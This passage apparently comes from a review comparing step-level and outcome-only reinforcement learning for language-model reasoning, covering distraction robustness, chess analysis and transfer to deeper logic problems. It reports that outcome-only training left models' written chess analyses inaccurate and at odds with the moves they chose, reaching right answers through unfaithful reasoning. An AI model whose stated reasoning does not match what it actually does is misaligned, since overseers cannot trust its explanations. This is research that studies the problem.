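| Qwen3-4B | misleading passage | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | random document | 11.6 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | unrelated chat | 23.0 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
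| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | misleading passage | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | random document | 45.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | unrelated chat | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | misleading passage | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The paper gives 55.5 as the last figure in the first row, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores it summarizes is 44.6. Even the corrected gain comes mostly from one reasoning dataset, BBEH-Mini, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. Without that rise, the source reward would have added only about 1 point in that row.

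On average, the outcome reward added 4.4 points and the source reward another 2.8. The outcome reward helped in eight of the nine settings and usually accounted for more of the gain than the source reward did. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine. Lee and colleagues nonetheless describe outcome-only training as failing to ensure robustness, and every model did remain well below its score on clean problems.

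This comparison is fairer than most, since both versions used the same model, data and algorithm. The test tasks and texts were new, but the three kinds of distraction also appeared in training, so we don't know whether the skill extends to other kinds, such as a faulty tool. The source reward also depends on a reference that identifies the helpful material. The outcome-only version never received this reference, so some of the 2.8 points may come from the information in it rather than from rewarding an intermediate step.

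### Sounder steps with the same accuracy

Step-level training can change a model's reasoning without changing how often it answers correctly. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, studied this in chess, where a program can check many of the claims in a written analysis. They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate 10,000 synthetic examples that analyse candidate moves in a fixed format. The format includes statements about captures, checks, the likely continuation and the chance of winning after each move.

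The models were then trained with GRPO on chess puzzles. One version received a reward only for the quality of its chosen move. Another also received a reward for each claim that agreed with the rules of chess or with Stockfish, a strong chess program. The stated chance of winning is a value in the usual reinforcement learning sense, except that it is based on Stockfish's evaluation of the position rather than the model's ability to play on. During training, the reward weights shifted towards the kinds of claim the model still got wrong.

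| Model | Training | Best move found | Error in stated chances of winning | Choice agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | with move reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | with move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | imitation only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | with move reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
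| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | with move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding the claims barely changed accuracy but greatly improved the analysis. With the move reward alone, the second model passed over its own top-rated move more than two thirds of the time. The first model began to analyse the same moves repeatedly, so its average number of distinct candidates fell from 2.20 to 1.65.

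Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic with a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model, which they trained and tested on GSM8K. Accuracy was 76.0% with outcome rewards alone and 76.3% when correct steps were also rewarded, while the share of correct calculations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. This shows that the method works in a second subject, which they present as generalisation to mathematics, but it does not show that a model trained on chess reasons better about arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that feedback on steps led to about the same accuracy as feedback on answers but more faithful reasoning.

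The test puzzles for both chess versions came from the same database as the training puzzles. A shortcut that finds the winning move in a tactical puzzle might fail in a quiet position with no immediate win, and a model with a sound analysis could do better there. This experiment does not show whether it would.

### Reasoning in a direction that training did not cover

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, measured transfer under much tighter control. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on stories about people, objects and family relations, so they knew everything it had seen. The model then trained with GRPO on four kinds of task:

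- deductive tasks, such as working out who holds a ball after a series of exchanges,
- abductive tasks, which ask for a missing event that would explain the known facts,
- inductive tasks, which ask for the rule behind several examples,
- analogies, which apply a relation between two people to another pair.

The problems varied in depth (the number of events in the chain of reasoning) and in complexity (the number of interacting people and side events). The first stage of training covered only depths 1 to 4 and the two lowest of six complexity levels. Zhu and colleagues then compared 15 ways to distribute the reinforcement learning problems and tested each model on all 60 combinations of depth and complexity, up to depth 10.

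The reward combined step correctness with the final answer:

R = 0.8 · P + 0.2 if the answer is right, otherwise 0

P is 1 if all the written steps match the reference solution and 0 otherwise, so a right answer with faulty steps earned only 0.2. In the test, an attempt also succeeded only if both the answer and the steps were right. The researchers measured how many more problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

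The gains on deductive, inductive and analogy tasks were about 50% to 70% as large on combinations that reinforcement learning had not covered as on those it had. On abductive tasks, the model did worse than before reinforcement learning, and the decline was statistically significant for six of the ten distributions tested.

Rewarding steps therefore did not guarantee transfer, even when most of the reward depended on them. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of reasoning. A deductive solution applies each event in turn to the current state, and this procedure stays the same in a longer story. An abductive solution must reconstruct the states on both sides of a gap and infer what happened between them, and side events make many wrong reconstructions look plausible.

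Training on problems with a range of both depths and complexities gave broader gains than extending only one of them, and mixing all levels from the start worked better than moving from easy to hard in stages. Every distribution used the same reward, so these comparisons isolate the effect of the data and don't measure the step component's contribution. The model is also about a tenth the size of the smallest models in most of this field. However, the researchers found that existing full-sized models also do worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones, so the gap is probably not a result of small size.

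### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether step-level training transfers, but they use different baselines and give the model different kinds of help. The next table lists the five studies that used models with at least 4 billion parameters. The last column compares the accuracy of step-level training with that of outcome-only training.

| Study | Outcome-only comparison | What was new in the test | Source of the step signal | Gain in points |
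|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O | online | subject | final answers | 1.5 to 2.8 over GRPO |
| DVO | offline only | very little | final answers | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| SWiRL | none | task and tool | a stronger model | unknown |
| Source reward | online | task, but not kind of distraction | known helpful material | 0.2 to 6.5 |
| Chess claims | online | nothing | chess program | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The most impressive figure, SWiRL's 16.9% gain, measures improvement over the model before SWiRL training. When researchers also trained a copy of the model on outcomes alone, step-level training usually beat it by a few points. SP3O's total gain of 40 points is much larger, but the comparison with GRPO makes it less impressive as evidence of transfer.

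Imitation is also a poor substitute for an outcome-only copy as a baseline. It made models worse in SWiRL's experiments, in most of Lee and colleagues' settings and on SciQ. A step-level method can therefore beat imitation by a wide margin on new problems simply because it uses reinforcement learning. This may explain part of OREO's result on household tasks, where it led rejection sampling by 1.4 points in familiar environments and 10.4 in new ones.

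Step signals from a judge, a reference passage or a chess program give the model information that the final answer doesn't. If a method that uses them transfers better, the cause could be this extra information, the finer division of credit or both. The comparison between SP3O and GRPO avoids this problem because both learn from the same final answers, but it also shows one of the smallest gains.

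Better steps should improve accuracy mainly when a model can't reach the right answer without them. In chess puzzles and primary-school arithmetic, models often reached the right answer despite a faulty explanation, and correcting the explanation hardly changed the score. Models are much less likely to solve logic-grid puzzles with faulty steps, and SP3O's lead was largest on those puzzles. These results tentatively support the expectation, but they come from different models and methods.

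Step values also have no direct effect on steps that the model never writes. They can make a good step more likely if it appears in training, but they don't supply a new method when a problem needs one. This fits the failure on abductive tasks outside the covered region. Yang and colleagues' supervised training had a similar limit, since its benefit nearly disappeared on problems seven steps longer than the longest in the training data.
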